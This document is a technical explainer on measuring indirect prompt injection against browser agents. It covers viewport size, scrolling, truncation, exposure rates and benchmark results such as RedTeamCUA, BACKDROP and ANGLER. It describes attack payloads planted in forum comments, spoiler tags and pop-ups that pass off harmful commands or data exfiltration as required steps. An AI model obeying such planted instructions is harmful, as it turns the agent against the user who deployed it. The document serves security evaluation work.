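# Viewport size, scrolling and page truncation in prompt injection tests of web agents

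## How a web agent receives a page and how injection attacks are scored

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. It reads pages and chooses clicks, typing and scrolling to carry out a task a user has described in ordinary language. Strangers write much of what it reads, and they can plant instructions in a page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They test for it by planting such instructions themselves and counting how often an agent follows them. The count depends on the model and on how much of the page the model receives, which is seldom all of it.

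The model acts on the browser only through a harness, software that captures each page, shortens it, passes it to the model and carries out the actions the model picks. An observation is what the harness gives the model at one step. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) formalizes the agent's work as a loop. At step t, the model picks an action based on its instructions, the current observation oₜ and any earlier observations the harness has kept. The action changes the page's state to sₜ₊₁, and an observation function Ω turns that state into the next observation: oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁). The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments). Window size and length limits are properties of Ω. Scrolling is an action that changes the state, so Ω returns a different part of the page.

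Suppose a user asks an agent to install a Python package that prints colored text in the terminal. The agent opens a forum, finds a thread on the subject, reads the replies and copies an installation command. An attacker has posted a comment in the same thread. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses comments of this kind in a sandbox that connects a desktop computer to working copies of a forum, a chat service and a file store. Each comment opens with a claim that it is important, then presents a harmful step as a prerequisite for the installation, and then gives the real installation steps. One harmful step deletes a directory of security settings, and another stops the service that handles remote logins. The attacker cannot read the user's request or the agent's prompt, and can write only where the site lets anyone write, so the attacker has to anticipate what visitors to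 the thread will want.

### From the server to the model

The forum's server answers the browser's request with HTTP headers (short technical fields), followed by the HTML of the page. As MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains, the browser converts this HTML into a tree of objects called the DOM (Document Object Model), with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. The DOM does not include the headers, so a harness that takes its page from the browser loses anything an attacker put in them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 70% of them were in parts of the response that a browser does not display, such as headers, metadata and comments in the source code. Site operators had put most of them there. Only 220 came from user contributions such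 as forum comments, the kind of injection in the example.

The browser then renders the page by applying the style rules, working out where each element goes and painting the result. Text styled with `display: none` stays in the DOM but does not appear on the screen. The browser also uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page for screen readers and similar aids. The tree records each element's name, role (such as link or button) and state (such as checked or collapsed). According to MDN's *ARIA* reference, `display: none` and `visibility: hidden` both remove an element from the tree, and so does the attribute `aria-hidden="true"`, which does not affect what appears on the screen.

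The harness then captures the page. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a widely used research harness that drives the Chromium browser and collects the DOM, the accessibility tree and a screenshot at every step. The screenshot shows only the part of the page in the viewport, according to *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks that runs on BrowserGym.

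The viewport is the rectangle of a page that the browser displays at one time. *Clarification on viewports*, a message on a W3C mailing list, quotes the CSS 2.1 definition, under which a browser should offer scrolling whenever the document is larger than the viewport. The browser may also rearrange the layout when the viewport changes size, so a narrower window can push a comment further down the page as well as crop it. If a thread is 6,000 pixels tall and the viewport is 720 pixels high, the first screenshot covers 12% of the thread. An attacker's comment that begins 2,400 pixels down is below the fold, meaning below the part of the page visible before any scrolling, and the agent needs three full-height scrolls to bring it into view. An agent that finds a plausible installation command in the first reply has little reason to scroll that far.

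BrowserGym leaves it to each agent's own code to filter the captured elements and convert the DOM or the accessibility tree into text. It also gives every element a visibility ratio between 0 and 1, which that code can use to discard off-screen elements. Two agents viewing the same thread on the same harness can therefore give their models different text.

The main reason for filtering is length. Models read text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The instructions, the user's request and the page must all fit in that window. On WorkArena, the HTML of a page runs from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Enomoto and colleagues found that on the benchmark's simpler tasks, GPT-5.1's input averaged 56,653 tokens per step with HTML and 6,720 with the accessibility tree. Including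 a screenshot with the tree added only about 700 tokens.

Early language models could not accept raw HTML of that size, so harness builders cut it. They still do, even though some models now have context windows of a million tokens, because irrelevant text also makes it harder for a model to reason. Whether this is still a good reason to cut depends on the model. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning effort set high, completed 73.3% of tasks from HTML and 55.8% from the accessibility tree, whereas the older Llama-3.1-70B completed 3.6% from HTML and 18.2% from the tree. A developer who gives each model the format that suits it also gives each a different portion of the page, so a comparison of their resistance to injection will reflect that difference.

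Last, the harness assembles the prompt, and it may leave out a comment that the model saw at an earlier step. If the harness keeps no history, the model at step 4 no longer has the page it read at step 3. Harness builders have a reason to keep little history, because it lengthens the input. In the same experiments, keeping nine past observations raised the input from 6,720 tokens to 39,011, and keeping only the changes between pages brought that down to 13,670.

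### One comment in three kinds of observation

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on self-hosted copies of shops, forums and other sites, and offers page content in three forms that later harnesses also use. Raw HTML contains the attacker's comment as text inside nested tags, surrounded by class names, links and the markup of the voting buttons. The accessibility tree reduces each element to its role, text and properties, and numbers it so that the model can act on it. For example, a shop's button appears as `[1582] Add to Cart`, and the model answers `click [1582]`. The comment appears in the tree as a few lines of plain text among others. A screenshot shows the comment as pixels, with its author's name, indentation and position in the thread visible as they would be to a person.

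The table follows the comment through all three forms of the page. It assumes that the harness captures the HTML and the tree of the whole page and has not yet shortened either. WebArena also has an option that limits every form to the viewport. For the two hiding techniques, the table agrees with the list in the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques*.

| How the comment sits in the page | Raw HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
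|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, inside the viewport | present | present | present |
| Visible, below the fold | present | present | absent until the agent scrolls |
| Under `display: none` | present | absent | absent |
| Under `aria-hidden="true"` | present | absent | present if inside the viewport |
| In a source-code comment | present | absent | absent |

The techniques in the last three rows require control over the site's markup, so someone who can only post in a forum can rarely use them. Forums do offer milder techniques, such as the spoiler tag, which covers text on the screen until the reader clicks it but leaves the words in the markup. *Agentic Browser Security*, by the browser company Brave, describes a demonstration against Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, in which the instructions were behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. The user opened the post and clicked the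 button for a summary.

Real pages are less tidy than the table. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), which builds a defense on the accessibility tree, reports that the tree may omit visible regions or show them only as placeholders or empty containers. A comment in plain view can therefore be missing from the tree even though nobody tried to hide it.

Even when the injected text reaches the model, its format affects how the model responds. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections, with the pages supplied in four formats. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% in formats that kept the page's structure. They attribute the drop to the structural cues. An observation format can therefore reduce successful attacks either by leaving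 out the injection or by making it easier for the model to recognize as someone else's text, and these two effects cannot be distinguished by counting successes alone.

### Indirect prompt injection and the attack success rate

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to turn the agent from the user's task. This works because the harness puts the user's request and the attacker's text into one prompt, and a language model cannot reliably tell the two apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. The indirect form entered the research literature with *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), whose experiments included an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, with a second instruction tied to a particular search query. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect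 prompt injection "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of all test runs in which the attacker's goal is reached:

ASR = successful runs ÷ all runs

One large public competition used the formula almost word for word. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models. Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers wrote the conversation in advance up to the decisive moment and inserted the attacker's text into its last segment. No agent had to find the right thread or scroll to the right comment, so every failed attack was against a model that had received the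 text.

Testers can define both the numerator and the denominator in different ways. For the numerator, they have to decide what counts as reaching the goal. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and also conceal it in its final answer, which is harder than performing the action alone. Liao and colleagues used scripts that check the state of the computer afterwards, for example whether a file is gone. They also reported a separate attempt rate, which includes agents that tried to do the harm but failed. For GPT-4o, the success rate was 66.2% and the attempt rate 92.5%.

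The denominator of an attack success rate can count examples rather than single runs. The main results in *RedTeamCUA* come from three runs of every example, and an attack counts as successful if any of the three succeeds. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, the reported rate would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A tester can also leave some runs out of the denominator. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published rates for its browser extension as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 without additional safeguards was 8.0%. The reason for such a restriction, given in a footnote to Anthropic's later announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, is that Claude's actions sometimes mean it never encounters the malicious instructions.

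Liao and colleagues met the same difficulty in preliminary trials, where GPT-4o often failed to navigate to the page that held the injection. They also ran a 50-task test in which agents had to find the page on their own. Attacks on OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial agent, succeeded in 5 of 50 runs (10%). Operator's safety check stopped 30 of the other runs. Operator ignored the injection in 6 and never reached the page in 4. The 10% rate counts those last two groups the same way, although the 4 runs don't show how Operator would have treated the injection.

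Four runs in 50 where the comment never reaches the model change the success rate little, but a small viewport or a tight length limit can produce many more such runs, and the score does not reveal them. A model that receives the comment in all 100 runs and follows it in ten has a success rate of 10%. So does a model that receives the comment in only ten of 100 runs and follows it each time. Unless the harness shows the model the comment in every run, the rate alone does not measure how often the model follows the comment when it receives it.

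## Exposure: whether the injected content reached the model

A run is exposed if the injected content appears in at least one observation that the harness sends to the model, after any cropping or truncation. The exposure rate is the share of all runs that are exposed. If an agent opens the forum thread containing the attacker's comment, the run is still unexposed if the comment stays below the viewport or past the length limit.

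Suppose a tester makes N runs, of which E are exposed. The agent carries out the attacker's goal in S₁ of the exposed runs and in S₀ of the others. Splitting the successes this way gives

ASR = (S₁ + S₀) ÷ N = (E ÷ N) × (S₁ ÷ E) + ((N − E) ÷ N) × (S₀ ÷ (N − E))

or, in words,

ASR = (exposure rate × ASR given exposure) + (non-exposure rate × rate of the same action without exposure)

This is true by definition, so it holds for every test. The ASR given exposure describes how the model treats an injection it has received. The last term covers agents that do what the attacker wanted without having received the instruction, either by mistake or because the user's own task calls for something similar. For example, an agent that has to email a report can pick the wrong address by mistake.

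If the last term is zero, the ASR given exposure is the ASR divided by the exposure rate. When few runs are exposed, even an ASR of zero is weak evidence about the model.

This caution applies to a result in *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests and uses it to evaluate eight defenses. CaMeL, a defense that tracks where each piece of data came from, had an ASR of 0.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. But the agent also completed 0.0% of the ordinary tasks with CaMeL in place, against 82.2% without it, and an agent that makes no progress on its task rarely reaches the injected text. *MetaPI* notes that these results partly reflect limits on payload delivery.

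Counting only exposed runs avoids this confusion but leaves a smaller sample. If 10 runs in 100 are exposed and the agent follows the injection in none of them, the true rate given exposure could be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

### When the last term can be ignored

The last term is negligible when the attacker's goal is something an agent would almost never do unprompted. In *Silent Egress* (2026), the goal was to make an agent send data to the attacker's web address, and the agent never contacted that address in 120 control runs on harmless pages. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, but the rate is probably much lower because an agent has no reason to contact an address it has never seen.

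Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) got the same result in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* by using an invented name. They tested agents that search the web and write reports. They added text to pages that the searches returned, and this text promoted a made-up product or restaurant. Reports mentioned the invented name only when a search had returned the altered text, so the formula reduces to its first term. For Co-STORM, one of the three systems, 60.6% of runs were exposed and 50.6% of those produced a mention. Multiplying the two rates gives 30.7%, the overall rate they report.

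A loose definition of success makes the last term large. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark whose harness planted an injection only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases, and gave no warning when none matched. The harness failed to deliver 39 of the 43 injections, but the benchmark still counted every scenario as an attack. It had reported an ASR of 62.8% (27 of 43 scenarios) for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. At least 23 of those 27 successes came from scenarios whose own injection was missing.

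Those successes had two causes. The shared test environment contained a single stock injection, which replaced the missing ones. The scoring also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, such as a database query, even if the user's task needed the same tool. After Shaw corrected both faults, the model received the injected text in 41 of 43 scenarios and followed it in none.

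Dividing by the exposure rate does not correct for a loose definition of attack success, because an agent that would have made the query without the injection also makes it in exposed runs. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The ASR was 21.7% when any use of the tool counted as success, and 1.2% when success depended on what the agent did with the tool.

The last term can also matter when the exposure rate is small. Suppose agents follow an injection in 20% of exposed runs and perform the same action in 1% of unexposed ones. If half the runs are exposed, the terms are 10% and 0.5%, and a tester can ignore the second. If a short window or a tight length limit cuts exposure to 5%, the terms are 1% and 0.95%, and nearly half of the reported successes are unrelated to the attack.

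### BACKDROP: exposure logged for 16 models

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, a benchmark that provides a measured value for every term. BACKDROP builds on AppWorld, which simulates nine apps for email, text messages, payments, shopping and similar uses. Lia and Dipta took 618 AppWorld tasks and planted up to four hazards in the records around each one. Each task has a clean version, one version for each hazard alone and a version with all of its hazards.

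The benchmark records whether each planted text reached the agent's observations. In one task, the user wants a new password for a payment account. The first hazard, the injection, is an email from an address that resembles the payment company's. The sender says the change will be reversed unless the reader replies with the new password. The second, which Lia and Dipta call authority, is a message from a real contact who asks for a change to the task, here a different password. The third, which they call boundary, is a request that needs an app outside the task, such as texting the password to a friend. The fourth is an error message that leaves it unclear whether the agent's change went through.

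In the versions with all the hazards, the injection reached the agent in 56.0% of runs, averaged over the 16 models. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs where it reached them. The usual score, which counts all runs, therefore understates by nearly half how often these agents follow an injection that reaches them. The other hazards seem to matter little, since agents followed the injection in 11.1% of runs when it was the only hazard.

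The pooled figures, which count every run equally, allow a check of the formula. The injection reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. Agents took the action it asked for in 20.4% of the exposed runs and 0.2% of the others:

(0.534 × 0.204) + (0.466 × 0.002) = 0.1089 + 0.0009 ≈ 11.0%

The models' separately reported rates over all runs also average 11.0% when each model is weighted by its number of attempts. The table applies the formula to the three hazards that consist of planted text.

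| Planted text | Exposed runs | Did it when exposed | Did it when not exposed | Rate over all runs, from the formula | Part due to unexposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 53.4% | 20.4% | 0.2% | 11.0% | about 1% |
| Authority | 74.2% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 37.2% | 5% |
| Boundary | 59.9% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 11% |

A tester can ignore the last term for the injection, but for the boundary request it is a ninth of the total, because agents sometimes make changes in apps outside the task for unrelated reasons.

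The formula holds for a single model or for pooled runs, but not generally for averages over models. The product of the averages, 56.0% and 19.5%, is 10.9%, above the reported 10.2%. Models with more exposure tend to follow the injected instructions less often, which makes the average of the products smaller than the product of the averages.

Exposure rises steeply with capability. The correlation between a model's exposure rate for the injection and its success on the clean tasks is 0.95 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.98). A selection of the models shows the pattern:

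| Model | Clean tasks completed | Runs exposed to the injection | Followed it, all runs | Followed it, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 48.9% | 40% | 13% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 59% | 8% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 75% | 14% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a slightly higher score than Qwen3 235B on the usual attack success rate, but in runs where the injection reached the model, Qwen followed it far more often. Qwen's overall rate was lower because it was exposed to the injection about half as often. A developer who replaces a weak model with a stronger one can likewise see the attack success rate rise even though the new model is better at ignoring injections. Users still face a greater risk in that case, because more attacks succeed. Lia and Dipta therefore count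 exposure as part of the risk of deploying an agent, and recommend that evaluations measure it separately from the agent's response.

The rate over exposed runs is not a perfectly fair comparison either, because agents choose what to read, so two models' exposed runs come from different mixtures of tasks and placements. Injections in text messages made the models fail 24.3% of the tasks they could otherwise complete, compared with 3.6% for injections in emails. A model that reads every text message but skips some emails will therefore look more likely to obey injections than a model with the opposite habit. To remove this effect, a tester has to compare models on the same scenarios with exposure guaranteed, as a decoupled test does by starting the agent where the injected content is.

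BACKDROP's agents call APIs that return records as text. They never see a rendered page, so viewport size and scrolling don't affect exposure. When an injection doesn't reach the model, it is usually because the agent did not request the record that contained it. The 70-step limit explains almost none of these cases, since fewer than 1% of runs reached it.

Lia and Dipta also made exposure more likely than in ordinary use. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, they added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages first. The injection still did not reach the model in 44% of runs, probably partly because about a third of the injections were outside email and text messages, for example in product listings, which the added sentence did not tell the agent to read. The 56% exposure rate is specific to this set-up. A web agent can miss an injection in all the ways these agents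 did, and it can also open the right page but receive only the part without the attacker's text.

### From exposure to a completed attack

A tester can establish exposure by checking the observation, without knowing anything about the model. Several more things have to happen before an attack succeeds. The model may notice the injected text, which is evident if it warns the user or mentions the instruction in its reasoning. It may engage, for instance by clicking the link in the text. It may attempt the harmful action, and may or may not complete it.

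*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these stages in 14,560 runs of an open-source agent framework. Its test tools returned the injected text when the agent read a page, file or email, and recorded any harmful action without carrying it out. Rule-based scoring classified 68.4% of runs as explicit refusals, 5.6% as full attack successes and 2.0% as partial successes. In another 21.6%, the injected text reached the model but had no visible effect.

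The refusals show that the model noticed the injected text, since it had to recognize the instruction in order to decline it. The 21.6% are harder to interpret, because the record would look the same whether the model recognized the instruction and silently moved on or passed over it as irrelevant. The record does establish that the text reached the model, so a tester can count these runs as evidence about the model, unlike runs in which the text never arrived.

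The timing of exposure also affects the later stages. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), over the first three turns, each additional turn before the payload appeared cut the odds of a successful injection to about a third. Either factor in the formula could explain this fall. By turn 3, an agent may be more committed to its plan, or it may have finished without making the call that would have returned the payload.

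### What ANGLER's click rate measures

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites, including copies of GitHub, Slack and YouTube. Its automated attacker, also called ANGLER, revises its attacks based on how earlier ones fared. Four of its five attack types put content on the page: an instruction within ordinary content, a pop-up, a warning banner and an advertisement. Each includes a button or link that leads to a second page with further instructions. The fifth adds the attacker's text to the user's request.

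For the page-based attacks, Huang and colleagues report how often the agent clicked, which measures engagement rather than completion. Across all models, agents clicked in 52.4% of pop-up runs, but only 17.1% of those runs ended with the attacker's goal achieved. Qwen3-VL clicked 69.2% of the time and completed the attack 8.0% of the time.

Two recent models rarely clicked the button. The click rate on any page-based attack was at most 5.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These low rates could mean that the models ignored the injected content or that they never observed it, because the denominator includes every page-based run, whether or not the button reached the model. Huang and colleagues publish no exposure rate, so exposure is certain only in runs with a click. ANGLER does distinguish the two cases internally. If the agent never observed an injection, the attacker changes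 the injection's position or timing, and if the agent observed it but didn't click, the attacker changes the wording.

The other models' results help estimate how often GPT-6.1 Sol was exposed to pop-ups. GPT-4o clicked in 83.3% of its pop-up runs, so it was exposed in at least that share of them. All eight models used the same harness, and a pop-up covers the page whatever the agent is doing. If GPT-6.1 Sol was exposed about as often as GPT-4o, it clicked in no more than about 6.5% of exposed runs. Its low click rate on pop-ups is therefore mostly due to the model's behavior rather than a lack of exposure.

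The same argument does not apply to instructions within ordinary content, where both recent models had a click rate of 0.0%. An agent that takes another route through the site, or does not scroll, may never receive these instructions. Qwen3-VL also had a rate of 0.0% on these attacks, but it clicked on two in three pop-ups, so it is unlikely to have recognized every comment as hostile. Low exposure may explain part of its zero rate, and perhaps part of the other models' rates as well.

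An attack placed in the user's request always reaches the model, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the attacker's goal in 32.5% of these runs. This doesn't show how the model would respond to an attack in a web page it was certain to receive. Models are supposed to follow the user's request and distrust web pages, so the rate may be higher than for web page attacks because of where the attack was placed, rather than because the model always received it.

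The attack success rate can exceed the click rate. When the injected instructions were within ordinary content, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 2.2% of runs, although it clicked the button in none of them. An agent can apparently reach the attacker's goal without clicking the button.

### Borderline cases

With rendered pages and multi-step runs, it is sometimes unclear whether the injected content "appears in an observation". A tester has to decide how to treat these cases before counting.

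The edge of the viewport can cut off an injected instruction partway through. If the attacker's comment begins 30 pixels above the bottom of the window, for example, the screenshot might show the line "Important: before installing, you must first run" but not the command that follows. The model cannot carry out a command it has not seen, so counting the run as exposed would wrongly treat its failure to comply as resistance. A sensible rule is to count a run as exposed only if the model received the part that specifies the harmful action, in this case the command. Partial exposure should be logged separately, because the visible half can prompt the agent to scroll down for the rest. Scrolling may also put the two halves in different screenshots, in which case the model gets the whole instruction only if the harness keeps past screenshots.

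**Text in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot.** ANGLER's harness gives the model both the accessibility tree and a screenshot of the viewport. If a comment is below the viewport but listed in the tree, the run counts as exposed, because exposure requires only that the content appear somewhere in the observation. An agent that received only the screenshot would not be exposed to that comment. The tester should record which format contained the text, since the format can change how a model responds.

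Some harnesses pass a long page to one model and give its summary to the model that acts. The first model is then exposed to the full injection, and the second only to whatever survives in the summary. If the summary omits the instruction, the system as a whole has blocked the attack, but the acting model's resistance has not been tested. If the summary paraphrases the instruction, for example by reporting that visitors must run a certain command first, the acting model is exposed, but a search for the attacker's exact words will miss it. The tester can split the first term of the formula into a separate rate for each step. Suppose the injection reaches the summarizing model in 90% of runs, survives into 30% of those summaries, and the acting model follows it in 40% of the cases where it survives. The ASR is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 10.8%, well below the 40% rate at which the acting model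 follows injections that reach it.

The deep-research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested present the same problem, although no summary is involved. The study counts an agent as exposed when a search returns the altered page text to the system. The system may then cut that text, or select only the passages most similar to the topic, before a model reads it. Their measure is therefore an upper limit on exposure as defined here, and a mention rate computed from it can understate how often the model repeats what it reads.

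A model may see the injected text at step 3 and no longer have it at step 6. The run still counts as exposed, since one observation is enough, but if the attack needs an action at step 6, it may fail because the harness dropped the text. In ANGLER, each step supplies the user's task, the page address, the previous action, the current tree and the current screenshot, so only the last action carries over from a page the agent has left. ANGLER's attacks get around this with the second page, which exposes the agent again after it clicks. An instruction such as "when you have finished, send the file to this address" has no second page, and works only if the model acts on it at once or the harness preserves it. For attacks of this kind, the tester needs a log of exposure at every step. Two harnesses with the same exposure rate may keep the text for different numbers of steps, and their success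 rates given exposure are then not comparable.

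## Viewport height and scrolling in agents that read screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots receives an injected comment only if the comment is inside the viewport when the harness takes the screenshot. A tester can calculate how many scrolls that requires from the page layout and window size, but has to measure whether the agent scrolls that far.

### The fold formula

Let y be the distance in pixels from the top of the page to the top edge of the injected text, h the height of the text, H the height of the viewport and s the distance the page moves in one scroll. The first screenshot shows the whole text if

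y + h ≤ H

Otherwise the agent needs

n = ⌈(y + h − H) ÷ s⌉

scrolls, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The expression y + h − H is the distance from the bottom of the window down to the bottom of the text, and each scroll removes s pixels of it. For an injection, h should run from the top of the comment to the bottom of the line that specifies the harmful action.

Suppose a comment is 60 pixels tall and begins 1,500 pixels down the page, and each scroll moves the page 500 pixels. The table shows how many scrolls it takes to reach the comment at three viewport heights. The last column shows the same for a comment that begins at 4,000 pixels.

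| Viewport height | Distance still to cover (first comment) | Scrolls, comment at 1,500 | Scrolls, comment at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 840 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,080 | 480 | 1 | 6 |
| 2,048 | none | 0 | 5 |

Increasing the viewport height from 720 to 2,048 pixels saves two scrolls in both cases. The agent can then see the comment at 1,500 pixels without scrolling. Reaching the deeper comment takes five scrolls instead of seven, which makes little difference because an agent that scrolls five times will often scroll seven times.

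Developers can choose H within wide limits. AWS's *ViewPort*, a reference page for a cloud browser for agents, lists an allowed range of 240 to 2,160 pixels, although its description of the same setting gives 600 to 1,080. To reach the comment at 1,500 pixels, an agent has to scroll three times with a height of 240 pixels and not at all with 2,160. Benchmarks have their own presets.

The formula assumes that s is no greater than H − h. With longer scrolls, a comment can be split between two screenshots, with neither showing all of it. For example, if a 720-pixel window moves 720 pixels at a time, its second and third screenshots cover pixels 720 to 1,440 and 1,440 to 2,160, so a comment from 1,400 to 1,460 is cut in both. Successive screenshots that overlap by at least the comment's height prevent this. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a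 window 1,200 pixels high and a scroll of 600, so most of the page appears in two successive screenshots if the agent keeps scrolling.

### Complications on real pages

Changing the width of the window also changes y. If text fills the window and the width drops from 1,280 to 800 pixels, the text takes up about 1.6 times as many lines. The comment then begins at about 2,400 pixels and is 96 pixels tall. An agent with a 720-pixel viewport needs four scrolls to reach it instead of two. Comparing a phone-sized window with a desktop-sized one therefore varies both the position of the injection and the height of the viewport.

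Agents that control a whole desktop receive a screenshot that includes the browser's tabs and address bar and often a taskbar. If these take up 140 pixels of a 1,080-pixel screen, H is 940 and the agent must scroll twice instead of once to reach the comment at 1,500 pixels. A paper that gives only the screen resolution therefore overstates the viewport height.

Pop-ups and fixed banners stay in place while the page scrolls, so an agent can see them without scrolling. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested agents on a copy of an Austrian news site with a strip fixed to the bottom of the window that read "Order Now". In tasks that led to a subscription, Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked the strip in 33 of 40 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 29 and GPT-4o in 17. In nearly all the other runs, the agents used a link in the page header, and they never used the banners at the side. These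 agents relied mainly on the DOM. OpenAI's Operator, which works from pixels, used the header link in all 30 of its runs. An agent will probably see a fixed element but may still click something else. Someone who can only post comments usually cannot create a fixed element, though a site's owner can.

Some harnesses capture the full page in one image, which removes the fold but can make the text too small to read. If a harness shrinks a 6,000-pixel page to 1,500 pixels, letters 16 pixels high shrink to 4. The comment is then in the observation but illegible, and a tester who checks only its coordinates will wrongly record an exposure. Running text recognition on the exact image the model received is a better check.

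Even when the screenshot isn't shrunk, a taller window makes the comment a smaller part of it. A 60-pixel comment takes up 8.3% of the height of a 720-pixel screenshot and 2.9% of a 2,048-pixel one. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) measured the effect of size for a different attack, which alters the pixels of an image on the page. Averaged over five open models, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the image covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Size may not affect written instructions the same way. If it does, a taller viewport raises the exposure rate but lowers the attack success rate given exposure, and the two changes partly cancel in the overall rate.

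Some sites load more content only when the reader nears the bottom of the page. Until then, a comment in the unloaded content is missing from full-page screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree, so an agent given text instead of screenshots would not see it either.

Pages also contain smaller areas that scroll separately, such as chat panels, tables and carousels. The formula applies to each area, with H as its height, but the agent has to notice that the area scrolls. Such areas are common on phones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 667 app screens with scrollable content for *Chart the Invisible*, and 303 had more than one scrollable area.

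Agents move down a page in different ways. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognize AI agents by their behavior, found that some agents scroll in several bursts, which suggests that they work from screenshots. Others jump straight to an element, which suggests that they work from the DOM. An agent that jumps from the top of a page to a button at 5,000 pixels passes the comment at 1,500 without capturing it. The automation library Playwright can also scroll an element into view automatically, so a click on a button below the fold may bring a nearby comment into the next screenshot even though the agent never chose to scroll. Testers should therefore determine exposure from the saved screenshots, not from the number of scroll actions in the log.

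### What makes an agent scroll

Many agents stop scrolling when they find an acceptable answer, so how far they scroll depends largely on where that answer is. Nitu and colleagues placed an offer for a combined digital and print subscription exactly one viewport below the fold. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all running in the open-source harness Browser Use, never retrieved it. Each chose a partly relevant offer that it found first. If the combined offer had carried an injection, all three would probably have had attack success rates near zero, however vulnerable they were to injections.

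The wording of the request made a large difference for one model. When Nitu and colleagues told the agents to browse the site for discount codes, Claude found the banner in 8 of 10 runs, Gemini in 1 and GPT-4o in none. GPT-4o mentioned the right banner once in its reasoning but answered with a different offer, so it was exposed to the banner in that run even though the run was scored as a miss.

In a harder version, the agents had to find a discount code on the tenth page of an endless feed, and none reached that page. Gemini scrolled an average of 0.7 times per run, GPT-4o 0.8 times and Claude 2.5 times, and no agent scrolled more than five times in a run. The agents gave up or tried other pages even when they had steps left. All three models are now old. Agents that rely on screenshots may scroll more than these did because they have no other way to read the rest of a page.

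Hu and colleagues tested how well newer agents decide when and how to scroll. They gave seven agents, including GPT-5.4, a phone screenshot and a description of an element to find. In 26 cases the element was visible and the agent had to click it. In the other 192 it was partly or wholly hidden, and the agent had to swipe the right area in the right direction. The agents chose correctly in 90.1% of the click cases and 42.9% of the swipe cases. They did better with vertical swipes (57.4%) than with horizontal ones (25.3%). In 83.7% of the failed swipe cases, the agent clicked something visible instead.

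These agents knew what they were looking for. An agent reading a forum has no reason to look for an attacker's comment, so it may be less likely to scroll to one unless the user's task leads it there, as a request to summarize the whole thread would.

In this test, visible signs of further content did not help the agents. They chose correctly in 36.8% of cases where part of the target was showing, and in 47.2% where it was almost or entirely out of sight. An agent may therefore be less likely than a person to scroll for the rest of an injection cut off by the edge of the window.

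Explicit hints from the harness work better. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to find the scrollable areas in a screenshot, mark them and add a note to the prompt. Across nine agents, this raised completion of tasks that required exploration from 64.8% to 82.7%. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) describes a similar aid for web pages, which records whether a page can scroll so that the agent does not mistake "not currently visible" for "not available". These hints are meant to help with ordinary tasks, but an agent that scrolls more will also come across more injected comments. Adding such a hint to a harness could raise the attack success rate even if the model that chooses the actions stays the same.

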